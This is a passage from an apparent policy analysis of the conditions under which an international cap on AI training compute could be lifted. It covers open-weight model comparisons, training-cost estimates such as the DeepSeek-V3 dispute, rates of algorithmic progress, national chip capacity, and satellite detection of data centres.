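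The rule also exempted closed models that companies made by further training an open-weight model, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or 25 percent of a base figure, whichever was higher. ArentFox Schiff takes the base to be the compute of the most advanced open-weight model, and Perkins Coie takes it to be the total training compute. If the open-weight model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the resulting model is exempt under both readings when a company adds 4 × 10^25 and controlled when it adds 8 × 10^25. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, has the same fraction in its conditions for data centres abroad, which could fine-tune a controlled model with up to 25 percent of the model's original training compute. A treaty could use this method to decide when a modified model counts as new, but a state that claimed to have built a model should have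 to supply far more than a quarter of the computation.

*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that the exemptions made the rule "largely symbolic". That is a fair criticism if the aim was to deny buyers a general level of ability, because a buyer whom the Bureau refused could download a model a few months behind. But a control can still protect a lead for as long as the lead lasts, and extending it to models that anyone can download would add no protection. The foreign-availability test rests on the same reasoning.

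The exemption was simpler to use than that test. An exporter could decide for itself whether its model qualified, relying on the Bureau's guidance or on technical opinions from two government bodies, or ask the Bureau to classify the model. The exporter did not have to prove that a foreign source existed, because an American open-weight model counted too.

Export law treats technology as published when the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it further. Epoch AI lists Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, as open-weight for non-commercial use only, and several other downloadable models as having restricted licences. An exporter and a regulator could argue over whether such a licence stops a model from counting as published, although the licence would not stop a terrorist from using it. A treaty would work better if its trigger depended on whether outsiders can obtain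 the file.

The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, shortly before exporters had to comply, so nobody found out whether companies would have classified their own models honestly.

### Why compute was the wrong yardstick

If the rule had survived, within a year it would not have responded to the spread of capability. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2 on the capabilities index, and Grok 4, a closed model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, scores 147.4. The difference is too small to mean anything, so anyone could by then download a model about as good as Grok 4. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, or 86 times as much. Because Kimi K2.5's training compute was far below 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would not have moved on either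 law firm's reading, and xAI would still have needed a licence to export Grok 4.

These estimates are uncertain, and Epoch labels the one for Grok 4 speculative. But Grok 4 would fall below 10^26 only if its estimate were five times too high, and Kimi K2.5 would rise above 10^26 only if its estimate were 17 times too low. The rule has the same weakness with other pairs of models. GPT-5 scores 150.0, higher than both Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5, but Epoch's speculative estimate for it is 6.6 × 10^25, so the rule would have left it uncontrolled while controlling the weaker Grok 4.

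The training compute of the best open-weight model can fall as performance rises. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, published in July 2024, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scored 128.1 in Epoch's October 2025 table. DeepSeek-V3, published that December, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 132.3. If "most advanced" means best-performing, the compute level the exemption is based on fell by a factor of eleven, even though the best downloadable model had improved.

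The opposite error is also possible. If xAI had published Grok 4 in February 2026, the public would have gained almost nothing, since Kimi K2.5 was already available. But if officials ranked published models by compute, the threshold would have risen fivefold to 5 × 10^26, exempting closed models that might be much more capable than either.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* describes two effects of more efficient training on the spread of capabilities. More developers can reach a given performance (the access effect). Each developer also gets better performance from the compute it has (the performance effect), so large investors can stay ahead while older capabilities spread. A threshold in FLOP captures neither effect, because it registers a change only when somebody publishes a larger training run, which may happen long after the capability has spread.

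A better exemption would have covered any closed model that scored no higher than the best open-weight model on agreed tests. In January 2026, it would have covered Grok 4 but not Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and would have stayed under control if its training had used more than 10^26 FLOP. This approach works for exports because the model already exists when the company applies, so officials can test it.

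A compute cap has to apply before training, when nobody knows how the model will perform, so negotiators cannot set it at "the performance of the best open-weight model". They could use the performance of published models to decide when the cap changes, but they would still need a separate rule for how high to raise it. A cap that followed the compute of the largest published run would have the problems described above, and a developer could also report a larger run than it had carried out to raise the cap. Anyone can read a model's size from its file, but usually only the developer knows how much data it processed in training.

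### Publishing or withholding a model on purpose

A single company can change the measured gap between open and closed models by publishing a model it already has. Meta published the parameters of Llama 4 in April 2025 but offered Muse Spark, released a year later, only as a service. In late April 2026, the best closed model in Epoch's table was GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.4, and the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6, a gap of about 8 points. Had Meta published Muse Spark, which scores 155.1, the gap would have been about 4. A treaty that lifted its cap when open models came within 5 points of the best closed model would then have lifted it because of one American company's choice.

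Such a reading would be accurate, because outsiders would really have gained the capability. But it would be a weak trigger, because a party to the treaty or a company the treaty restrains could cause it. A company that expected to earn more without the cap than from selling access to one model would have a reason to publish that model's weights. Publishing would also remove an advantage its rivals might otherwise keep, so a company that was behind would gain the most.

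The parties could reduce the risk by requiring comparable models from two unrelated developers in different countries. In the example, Muse Spark would not have counted until another developer published a model as good, and the second-best score, 151.6, would not have met the condition. This rule protects a treaty meant as insurance against being overtaken, but it does not suit a treaty against misuse, because a single developer can publish a dangerous model.

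A stagnant open-weight score is no evidence that a capability has stopped spreading, because developers can keep improving models without publishing them. Withholding a model is easier than publishing it and harder to detect. The leading open-weight models of 2026 include Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from Chinese companies. For comparison, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scores 140.8 in Epoch's May table. If the Chinese government wanted a cap to continue, it could tell a handful of companies to stop publishing. Their work could continue in private while the best published score stayed the same.

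Developers might also stop releasing open weights for reasons unrelated to the treaty. They may want to charge for access, or governments may forbid them to publish dangerous models. American policy is unsettled. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's new voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but apparently does not cover open ones. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions*, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". OpenAI and Google signed it too within a day or so.

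The treaty would probably make open-weight releases rarer. Parties that capped training to keep a capability scarce would have good reason to ban one another's companies from publishing models that had it. If they enforced the ban, new open-weight models at that level would come only from outsiders or violators. Such a release would then be a good warning that someone beyond the treaty's control had the capability, but open-weight releases would no longer track the parties' ordinary progress.

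### Training on a stronger model's answers

A developer can also raise its model's score by distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a small student model can become nearly as capable as its teacher with less compute. The paper uses the example of the European Union's AI Act, which places extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A student could stay below that threshold while its teacher was above it.

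Distillation complicates the evidence from open-weight models because the leading ones come from Chinese companies, while the strongest closed models are American. Ahmed and Lifland et al. both treat distillation as one source of Chinese progress.

Outsiders cannot easily establish how much of the Chinese progress depends on distillation. The American provider holds the records of who sent which questions, and the company that sent them may have used false names or intermediaries. Similar answers are weak proof by themselves, because public web pages now contain a lot of chatbot text and two models may have learned from the same pages. An accused company could also point out that it trains its own base models and publishes methods that others have checked. The parties to a treaty should expect a leading state to claim that a rival's model is a copy and the rival to deny it, with neither able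 to prove its case from the published weights.

Z.ai's announcement of GLM-5.3 does not show whether the model's gains relied heavily on distillation or not at all. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company's announcement that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is the stage at which a developer could most easily use another model's answers, but developers also use it to improve models with their own exercises and automatic checks.

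Whether it matters how a published model acquired its abilities depends on why the parties capped training. If they feared misuse, it does not, because an attacker can use the abilities of any published model. These abilities also last, because a developer that blocks foreign accounts cannot remove what a student model has already learned from the developer's model.

If the parties wanted insurance against being overtaken, it matters a great deal how much open models rely on distillation from closed ones. Suppose closed and open models both gain 14 points a year, the open models are 8 points behind, and distillation accounts for 4 of the open models' 14 points. If closed developers then cut off access completely, open models would gain only 10 points a year, and the gap would grow to 12 points after one year and 16 after two. At the leaders' rate of progress, the lag would double from about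 7 months to about 14 over those two years. Open models could then stop meeting a condition that moves with the frontier, even if they had met it while they had access, but they would remain above any fixed reference level they had already passed.

A cap would also make copied progress look more impressive than it is, because it slows the best models. Models distilled from them would close the gap even if their developers could not have made the same advance alone. Lifting the cap would then let the leaders move ahead again. The parties could test for this by measuring the gap before and after a year in which the leading companies closed their models to the followers. They would have to trust the leaders to close access fully, and the followers would have to give up a year of ordinary commercial use as well as distillation.

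## Estimates of training cost

Open-weight models show what outsiders already have, but not how many more states or companies could build such a model if they chose to spend the money. Under a cost condition, the parties would lift their limits once training a model of a stated capability level costs less than a stated sum. For example, they might set the threshold at $10 million for a model as good as the best one at signing.

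None of the seven types of condition that Finke graded rests on cost, but a cost condition is attractive because the price of a training run roughly indicates how many actors could pay for it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) warned in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that only a few large companies and governments could pay for frontier training runs if costs kept growing. If a run cost $10 million, nearly every government and a great many companies could afford one.

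A cost condition counts everyone who could pay for a model, including some who could not build one. A state under export controls may have the money for chips that nobody will sell it, and a rich company may lack engineers who have trained a large model before.

The reference level also has to be fixed. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027 if this continued. Without a cap, a condition tied to the newest model would become harder to meet every year. Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper methods do not reverse this trend because companies put the savings into training more capable models.

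### Three ways to estimate the cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated costs in three ways, all of which start from chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run.

The rental method multiplies chip-hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. It is simple, but it tends to overstate what large developers pay, because they own their chips or negotiate private rates.

The amortized method charges the run for the value that the hardware loses while it is in use. Cottier and colleagues assume that a chip loses value as better ones appear, keeping about 72 percent of it after a year. Their formula is:

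Hardware cost = chip-hours × (value of one chip at the start ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the annual rate of loss. An H100 cost about $31,250 in 2025, so by this formula it loses about $1.15 of value an hour. Cottier and colleagues then add electricity, which they estimate from the chip's power rating and the local price.

The development method also covers the work that leads up to the final run. Cottier and colleagues multiply the compute of that run by 1.2 to 4 to allow for experiments and failed attempts, then add the pay of researchers and engineers. They estimate team size from the contributors listed in the developer's paper, and for most models they assume that a typical contributor spent about a fifth of their time on the project. For the four models they examined this way, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total cost and energy 2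 to 6 percent.

Rental estimates were about twice as high as amortized ones on average. Estimates for a single model vary much more, depending on which costs they include. For OpenAI's GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of the final run at $40 million and the hardware cost of the whole development at about $90 million. If hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, as it did across their four models, developing GPT-4 cost roughly $140 million to $190 million. Buying the chips and servers outright would have cost about $800 million, 20 times the amortized cost of the final run.

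### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) puts the cost of training the model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. Pre-training, the main stage, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek multiplied the total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

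DeepSeek stated that its $5.576 million figure covers only the official training run and excludes earlier research and trial experiments. The company did not rent the servers, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Anthropic CEO downplays DeepSeek models, calls for more chip sanctions*, so the figure is what renting them for that run would have cost.

Many people doubted the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3, but outside checks support them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates that the training took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, by multiplying the 37 billion parameters active for each token (word fragment) by the 14.8 trillion tokens in the training data and by six operations for each pair. DeepSeek's cluster could have done that in 55 days at 23 percent of its theoretical speed, a rate the article calls unspectacular. The article found no evidence of under-reporting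 and estimated that turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 cost about $1 million more.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) tests general formulas for training compute against the same run. The formulas predict 2.5 million chip-hours, about 10% below DeepSeek's count, but a cost of only $2.9 million. Almost all of the difference in cost comes from the assumed price of a chip-hour, which works out to $1.16 instead of DeepSeek's $2.

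The higher estimates concern the company's total spending. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) called the $6 million figure "wrong" as a measure of what the model cost. They believed DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and were confident it had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history. They put the total cost of its servers at about $1.6 billion and their operating costs at $944 million. DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training.

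| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $3.2 million | Value the chips lost during the final run, at $1.15 an hour |
| $5.6 million | Rent for the final run, at $2 an hour |
| $9 million to $44 million | The final run plus experiments and staff |
| $64 million | Price of the 2,048 chips |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history |
| $1.6 billion | All the servers that DeepSeek and High-Flyer use |

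The $3.2 million, the $64 million and the range are rough calculations. The first two are based on the assumption that an H800 cost as much as an H100 did in 2025. The range comes from applying Cottier and colleagues' factors to DeepSeek's rental figure, although they derived those factors from other companies' models.

DeepSeek's figure and Patel's can both be right. The $5.6 million is roughly what it would cost to train V3 again using the method already developed, while the $1.6 billion pays for an organisation that can develop the method, train a series of models and serve them to the public. Amodei made much the same distinction. He took DeepSeek's figure at face value but objected to comparing the cost of one model with the total spending of American companies. By his account, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. He had an interest in the matter because he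 was defending export controls on a competitor's country, but his distinction holds regardless.

A treaty would have to choose which of these costs to count. A newcomer in 2025 did not need to spend $1.6 billion, because DeepSeek had published its methods and cloud companies rent out chips. But $5.6 million was too low, because a newcomer would still have made mistakes and paid engineers. The range of $9 million to $44 million is probably closest to the cost the parties would want to know, and a threshold of $10 million falls inside it.

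### How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

To predict when a cost condition might end the cap, the treaty's parties would need to know how quickly better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Estimates of this rate differ by a factor of twenty.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, a fall of roughly threefold a year. The estimate is based on more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. Its 95 percent interval is 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

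*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, gives a newer estimate: the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50. The range is so wide because the estimate depends on how much capability extra compute adds when methods stay the same. If extra compute adds little, better methods must account for more of the progress. The paper measured this effect on three families of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes trained using the same recipe. Using Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one. The paper does not explain why Llama 3.1 differs so much.

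The MIRI post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the high end of the estimates. It estimates how quickly developers come to need less compute to match a capability level that somebody has already reached. A condition with a fixed reference level depends on this rate. The weighted average of the post's estimates is a 60-fold reduction a year, and the median is 16-fold. Its forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200. One reader commented that yearly falls of 16-fold to 26-fold were reasonable, or slightly high, for the cost of achieving benchmark scores, but overstated the improvement in methods. The objection has some merit, because developers can raise benchmark scores without a matching gain in general ability.

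Suppose a model at the reference level costs $1 billion to train when the treaty is signed, and the limits lift when that cost has fallen a hundredfold, to $10 million. The table shows how long this fall takes at each rate. In the last column, chip performance per dollar also rises by a factor of 1.38 each year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source | Years to a hundredfold fall in compute | Years to a hundredfold fall in cost |
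|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | Ho, Denain and colleagues | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 16-fold | MIRI post, median | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI post, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.0 |

A government that signed expecting to gain four years might gain only one. The full range that Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate is even less helpful, because at its lower bound better methods would never reduce the training cost.

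The training costs of actual models offer a rough check. DeepSeek reported that V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o, which ranks above the original GPT-4 on the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues. If GPT-4's rental cost was twice its amortized cost, which is the average ratio, it was about $80 million in March 2023. V3 cost $5.6 million 21 months later, a 14-fold fall, or about 4.6-fold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. This compares only one pair of models. Because V3 was the better model, the cost of reaching a constant level of capability probably fell faster.

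Past rates may also be a poor guide to the future. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured efficiency gains at 2023 levels of compute to a single change, the move to the transformer, the design nearly all current language models use. It describes long periods of small refinements interrupted by rare jumps, and finds much smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. A yearly average could therefore be badly misleading over the few years a treaty might last.

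Restrictions on research, which both MIRI's draft and *The Closing Window* (2026) include, would also slow the fall in training cost. If methods stopped improving, cost would fall only as chips improved, and at 1.38-fold a year a hundredfold fall would take more than 14 years.

### The price of running a model

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. They measured the price of using a finished model to answer the test questions, not the cost of training it. They attribute about threefold a year to better methods, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this threefold figure with Ho and Besiroglu's eight-month halving and Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and argues that the three describe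 quite different things even though the numbers nearly match.

The price of running a model also includes the seller's profit. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $2.20 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable o1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's markup. A price war could therefore lower the price without changing anyone's ability to build a model. The price still matters to a treaty about misuse, because it limits how much harm someone can do with a model they already have. Drafters who want to track it should put it in a separate clause.

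### Cost against the three tests

Reported training costs are easy to manipulate. A company that wants the cap lifted can report only the cost of renting chips for its final training run, as DeepSeek openly did, while one that wants to keep the cap can include every failed experiment and every salary. Governments can distort the figure too. Free electricity would make little difference because energy is a small share of the total, but a state that gave a company its chips could remove about half the cost from its accounts. The model would then look cheap, though no company without similar state support could match the price.

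Outsiders can observe very little of what they need to estimate training cost. They can measure the size of an open-weight model, but Amodei notes that they cannot verify how much text the developer trained it on, and doubling the text would roughly double the cost. For a closed model they may not know the size either, and Amodei declined to give an exact cost even for his own company's model. Even developers that publish a good deal leave large gaps. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million chip-hours for OpenAI's gpt-oss and about 6 million for Apertus-70B, but no dollar cost for either. For ERNIE 4.5, it lists the number of chips but not the hours.

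Google trains its models on its own chips, which have no market price because it does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one generation of these chips cost about $2,200 each to make and would have sold for about $12,100. They used a figure in between, but an American negotiator could defend using either the manufacturing cost or the estimated sale price.

The parties would also find it hard to agree on a currency. A Chinese company that spends 70 million yuan on a model spends $9.7 million at 7.2 yuan to the dollar and $10.3 million at 6.8, so a change in the exchange rate could determine whether a $10 million condition is met. Chip prices cause a similar problem. If the rent of an H800 doubled to $4 an hour, the cost of repeating V3 would rise from $5.6 million to $11.2 million, and the capability would appear scarcer although nobody had lost it. Patel and colleagues reported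 that demand for new models was already pushing up the prices of Nvidia's chips.

### Whether an agreed formula would help

The parties could remove much of the variation in cost estimates by agreeing on a formula in advance. The formula might multiply chip-hours by a standard price, then by a factor for experiments. The standard price would be an average over a year and over several named cloud companies, in dollars of the year of signing. Subsidies and exchange rates would no longer matter, because the formula would not use anyone's actual spending.

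The estimate would have to be a range. For DeepSeek-V3, a price of $1.15 to $2 per GPU-hour and a multiplier of 1.2 to 4 to account for experiments give $3.8 million to $22 million, excluding staff costs. A treaty could require the top of the range to fall below the threshold, which would guard against lifting the cap too early. This would also delay lifting it, because at the rates in the table's last column, cost takes 5 to 15 months to fall from the top of the range to the bottom.

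If the parties agree on a standard price per chip-hour, the formula only converts compute into dollars, and they might as well write the condition in FLOP. The agreement would settle disputes about prices, but the parties would still need to know the least compute with which anyone could reach the reference level, and that figure is in the developers' private records.

A state claiming that the condition had been met could supply the missing fact by training a model to the reference level in front of inspectors, who would count the chip-hours and test the model. The run would be hard to dispute, and for a model like V3 it would cost a few million dollars. It would give only an upper limit on the training cost, since another developer might know a cheaper method and keep it secret, so the condition would tend to be met late. The parties would also have to permit the run. V3 took about three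 times the compute that MIRI's draft allows, so a run of that size would need an exemption from the draft's cap.

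## Counting the states able to train at a given scale

A large training run needs more than money, so a treaty could skip the cost estimate and count the states that have what such a run requires. For example, the parties might lift their limits once five states could carry out a run of 10^26 FLOP. They would have to decide whether to count states that have trained such a model or states that could train one. South Korea and Japan have about the same data centre capacity, but only South Korea appears on the best-known list of countries with strong models.

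### Microsoft's list of seven countries

That list comes from the *AI Diffusion Report*, which Microsoft's AI Economy Institute released at the end of October 2025. The report found that only seven countries had a model among the world's top 200. *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (Waters, 2026) gives each country's distance from the best model, OpenAI's GPT-5. The last column of the table counts the countries that would pass if a treaty set its limit at that distance.

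| Country | Months behind GPT-5 | Countries that pass at this limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0 | 1 |
| China | 5.3 | 2 |
| South Korea | 5.9 | 3 |
| France | 7.0 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 7.7 | 5 |
| Canada | 7.8 | 6 |
| Israel | 11.6 | 7 |

A six-month limit would admit three countries, and an eight-month limit would admit six. The score needed to make the top 200 also keeps rising, because American and Chinese companies release many models a year, often in several sizes, and each new one that scores well pushes another out. A country could therefore drop off the list without its model getting any worse.

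According to The Asia Business Daily's *MS*, the institute compared the best model from each country on seven benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks include SciCode and LiveCodeBench for programming, and MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam for knowledge. The institute converted scores into months by comparing release dates. DeepSeek V3.1, released in September 2025, did about as well as OpenAI's o3, released that April, so China was 5.3 months behind.

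This is a backward lag, but it stops growing on the day the trailing model comes out. Google released the British entry, Gemma 3 27B, in March 2025. If the institute calculated its 7.7-month lag in the same way, Gemma matched a level first reached in about July 2024, 15 months before Microsoft published its list. A country that released one good model and then stopped developing them would keep its short lag until the leaders' new models pushed that model out of the top 200.

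Some readers took the numbers as forecasts. Lim Woohyung, president of the laboratory that built South Korea's EXAONE 4.0, told The Asia Business Daily that the 5.9 months meant a Korean model as good as GPT-5 could appear within six months. The figure doesn't support that, because it measures how long Korean models took to match earlier frontier models, and matching GPT-5 could take a different amount of time.

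The list also depends on how one assigns a company to a country. KMJournal names Gemma 3 27B as the United Kingdom's model. Its developer, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If the treaty credited models to the parent company's home, Britain would lose Gemma and might drop off the list. If it credited them to the laboratory's headquarters, Britain could also claim Gemini, Google's much stronger closed model, and would be close to the frontier. The seven could become six, or Britain could move from fifth place to second, without any new training. Israel's place rests on Jamba Large 1.7, from a single firm, AI21 Labs, according to CTech's *Israel among global AI leaders, Microsoft report*, so a foreign purchase of that firm could remove Israel from the count.

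Microsoft has not updated its ranking of national models. The January and May 2026 editions of its report measure how many people use AI, not which countries have the best models. The ranking is now a year old, and the best model changes every few months. A treaty that used it would need to make someone responsible for updating it, preferably not a company that sells the leading country's models.

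### What a top-200 model says about scale

A place among the top 200 doesn't show that a country can train at any particular scale. South Korea's EXAONE 4.0 has 32 billion parameters. By the six-operations rule used to estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP on a model that size would need about 520 trillion tokens, some 35 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used. EXAONE 4.0 almost certainly took far less compute than 10^26 FLOP. It shows that South Korea can build a good small model, but not whether the country could carry out a run at that scale.

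Microsoft's list of seven countries also leaves out those whose large models later fell behind, such as the United Arab Emirates. In 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that training took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. The United Arab Emirates would count as having trained at 10^24 FLOP, although its engineers used chips rented from Amazon.

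### How many chips a run takes

Counting the states that could train at a given scale starts with the number of chips a run needs. MIRI's draft assumes roughly 10^15 operations a second for Nvidia's H100. A chip spends much of its time waiting for data, and at an assumed 40 percent of full speed it performs about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Dividing the total operations in the run by that figure gives the number of chips.

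The table adds rough figures for power and cost. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google site has 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt (GW) of such power, including the chips, building and land.

| Training run | Chips for 90 days | Power for computing equipment | Cost of the data centre |
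|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.4 MW | $15 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 4 MW | $150 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 38 MW | $1.5 billion |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 380 MW | $15 billion |

A wealthy university could buy the equipment to train a model at 10^24 FLOP, where MIRI's draft would set its cap, but only a few governments and companies could buy enough to train one at 10^27.

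These numbers change with each assumption. Epoch AI rates the same H100 at 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second because it counts arithmetic in a less precise 8-bit format, which most developers of the largest models now use for training. If a treaty adopted that rating and kept the 40 percent assumption, a 10^26 run would need about 16,000 chips. DeepSeek's chips averaged roughly 3 × 10^14 operations a second each in pre-training V3, below the 4 × 10^14 assumed above. At that rate, the 10^26 run would need about 41,000 chips.

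For example, suppose ten states have 5 million, 1 million, 300,000, 100,000, 50,000, 20,000, 8,000, 2,000, 500 and 100 chips of this kind. These figures are invented, but the steep drop from the leaders to the rest is realistic.

| Training run | States able, at 10^15 per chip | States able, at Epoch's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 9 | 9 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 | 8 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 5 | 6 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 | 3 |

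Lowering the threshold from 10^27 to 10^24 FLOP raises the count from two states to nine. A condition that required six states at 10^26 would be met under only one of the two chip ratings. Allowing 180 days for the run instead of 90 halves the number of chips needed, just as the higher rating does. A treaty that named a number of FLOP but no chip rating, efficiency or duration would leave the count open to dispute. Without a time limit, a state with 100 chips could claim that it was able to train anything eventually.

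Even a corrected national chip count overstates what a state can train. The chips have to be in one cluster, or in several with very fast connections between them, so a state with 32,000 chips spread over 20 universities and companies could not simply pool them. Most of the chips are also in use answering customers' questions. A government could order that work to stop, though this would disrupt the service, and the treaty would have to say whether a capability that depends on such an order counts.

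### What is known about each country's computing capacity

Public figures on national computing capacity are much less precise than the arithmetic. According to Microsoft's report, the United States and China host 86 percent of the world's data centre capacity. Waters gives the underlying International Energy Agency estimates as 53.7 GW for the United States and 31.9 GW for China. KMJournal, describing the same report, gives 11.9 GW for the European Union and 6.9 GW each for South Korea and Japan.

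These numbers are inconsistent. If the two leaders' 85.6 GW were 86 percent of the total, the rest of the world would have only about 14 GW, but the EU, South Korea and Japan alone have 25.7 GW. On these figures, the two leaders have at most 77 percent. Since 85.6 is close to 86, somebody may have mistaken a sum in gigawatts for a percentage. A treaty secretariat would have to catch such an error before using the figures to decide whether a cap ends.

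Data centre capacity in gigawatts covers email, films and banking as well as AI. If only 1 percent of South Korea's 6.9 GW went to AI chips, that would be 69 MW, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run. If the chips were older or scattered, 69 MW might not be enough.

Direct counts of AI chips are better evidence, but they are incomplete. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) collected data on 500 clusters and found that the United States had about 75 percent of their combined performance and China about 15 percent. It estimates that those clusters held only 10 to 20 percent of the world's total. Its figures may be roughly right about the two leaders, but they can't rule out a large cluster in another state. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a successor to that database, with more than 500 clusters, and a newer database of large data centres, which in September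 2026 covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute.

By 6 November Epoch AI had raised its estimate of its coverage, measured in compute, to 45 percent, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. Most of the sites are in the United States, though Epoch accepts smaller sites abroad to improve the geographical balance. Suppose that ten states outside the leading two each had a single cluster large enough for a 10^26 run. If Epoch had a 45 percent chance of finding each cluster, it would find four or five on average, and between three and eight across the interval. In practice it would probably find fewer, because the 45 percent is a share of compute and Epoch covers giant sites better than small ones.

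The evidence on a few sites is good enough to place a state above a given threshold. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Since Colossus 2 is the largest, it must have at least as much capacity as Google's Omaha site, so Horinger has the equivalent of at least 14,000 H100s, more than four times what a 10^25 run needs. Horinger would also pass the 10^26 threshold if Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than about 460,000 H100s, which it probably does. China therefore looks able to train at 10^26 on chips of its own design. It is less clear whether it has done so, since Epoch estimates that the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 took far less computation than that. A treaty could therefore count China, the world's second-largest AI power, if the trigger is being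 able to train at that scale, but not if the trigger is having done so.

### What can be seen from outside

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI recognises them in satellite images by three things that warehouses and factories rarely have together: rows of cooling units with fans, a line of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite show when a company clears the land and adds the roofs. Sharper commercial images, at 30 centimetres or less per pixel, let an analyst count the fans.

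Epoch estimates a data centre's power from its cooling fans, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. It fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model uses a cooling unit's type, floor area, and number and size of fans to predict how much heat the unit can remove. One of Google's buildings at Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gives 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch divides the cooling capacity by an overhead factor to get the power available for computing, and estimates that 80 percent of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

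When Epoch analysed a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. In the United States, analysts can often fill such gaps using the permits companies need for diesel generators. Elsewhere the documents may not be online, and in China the substations are often indoors.

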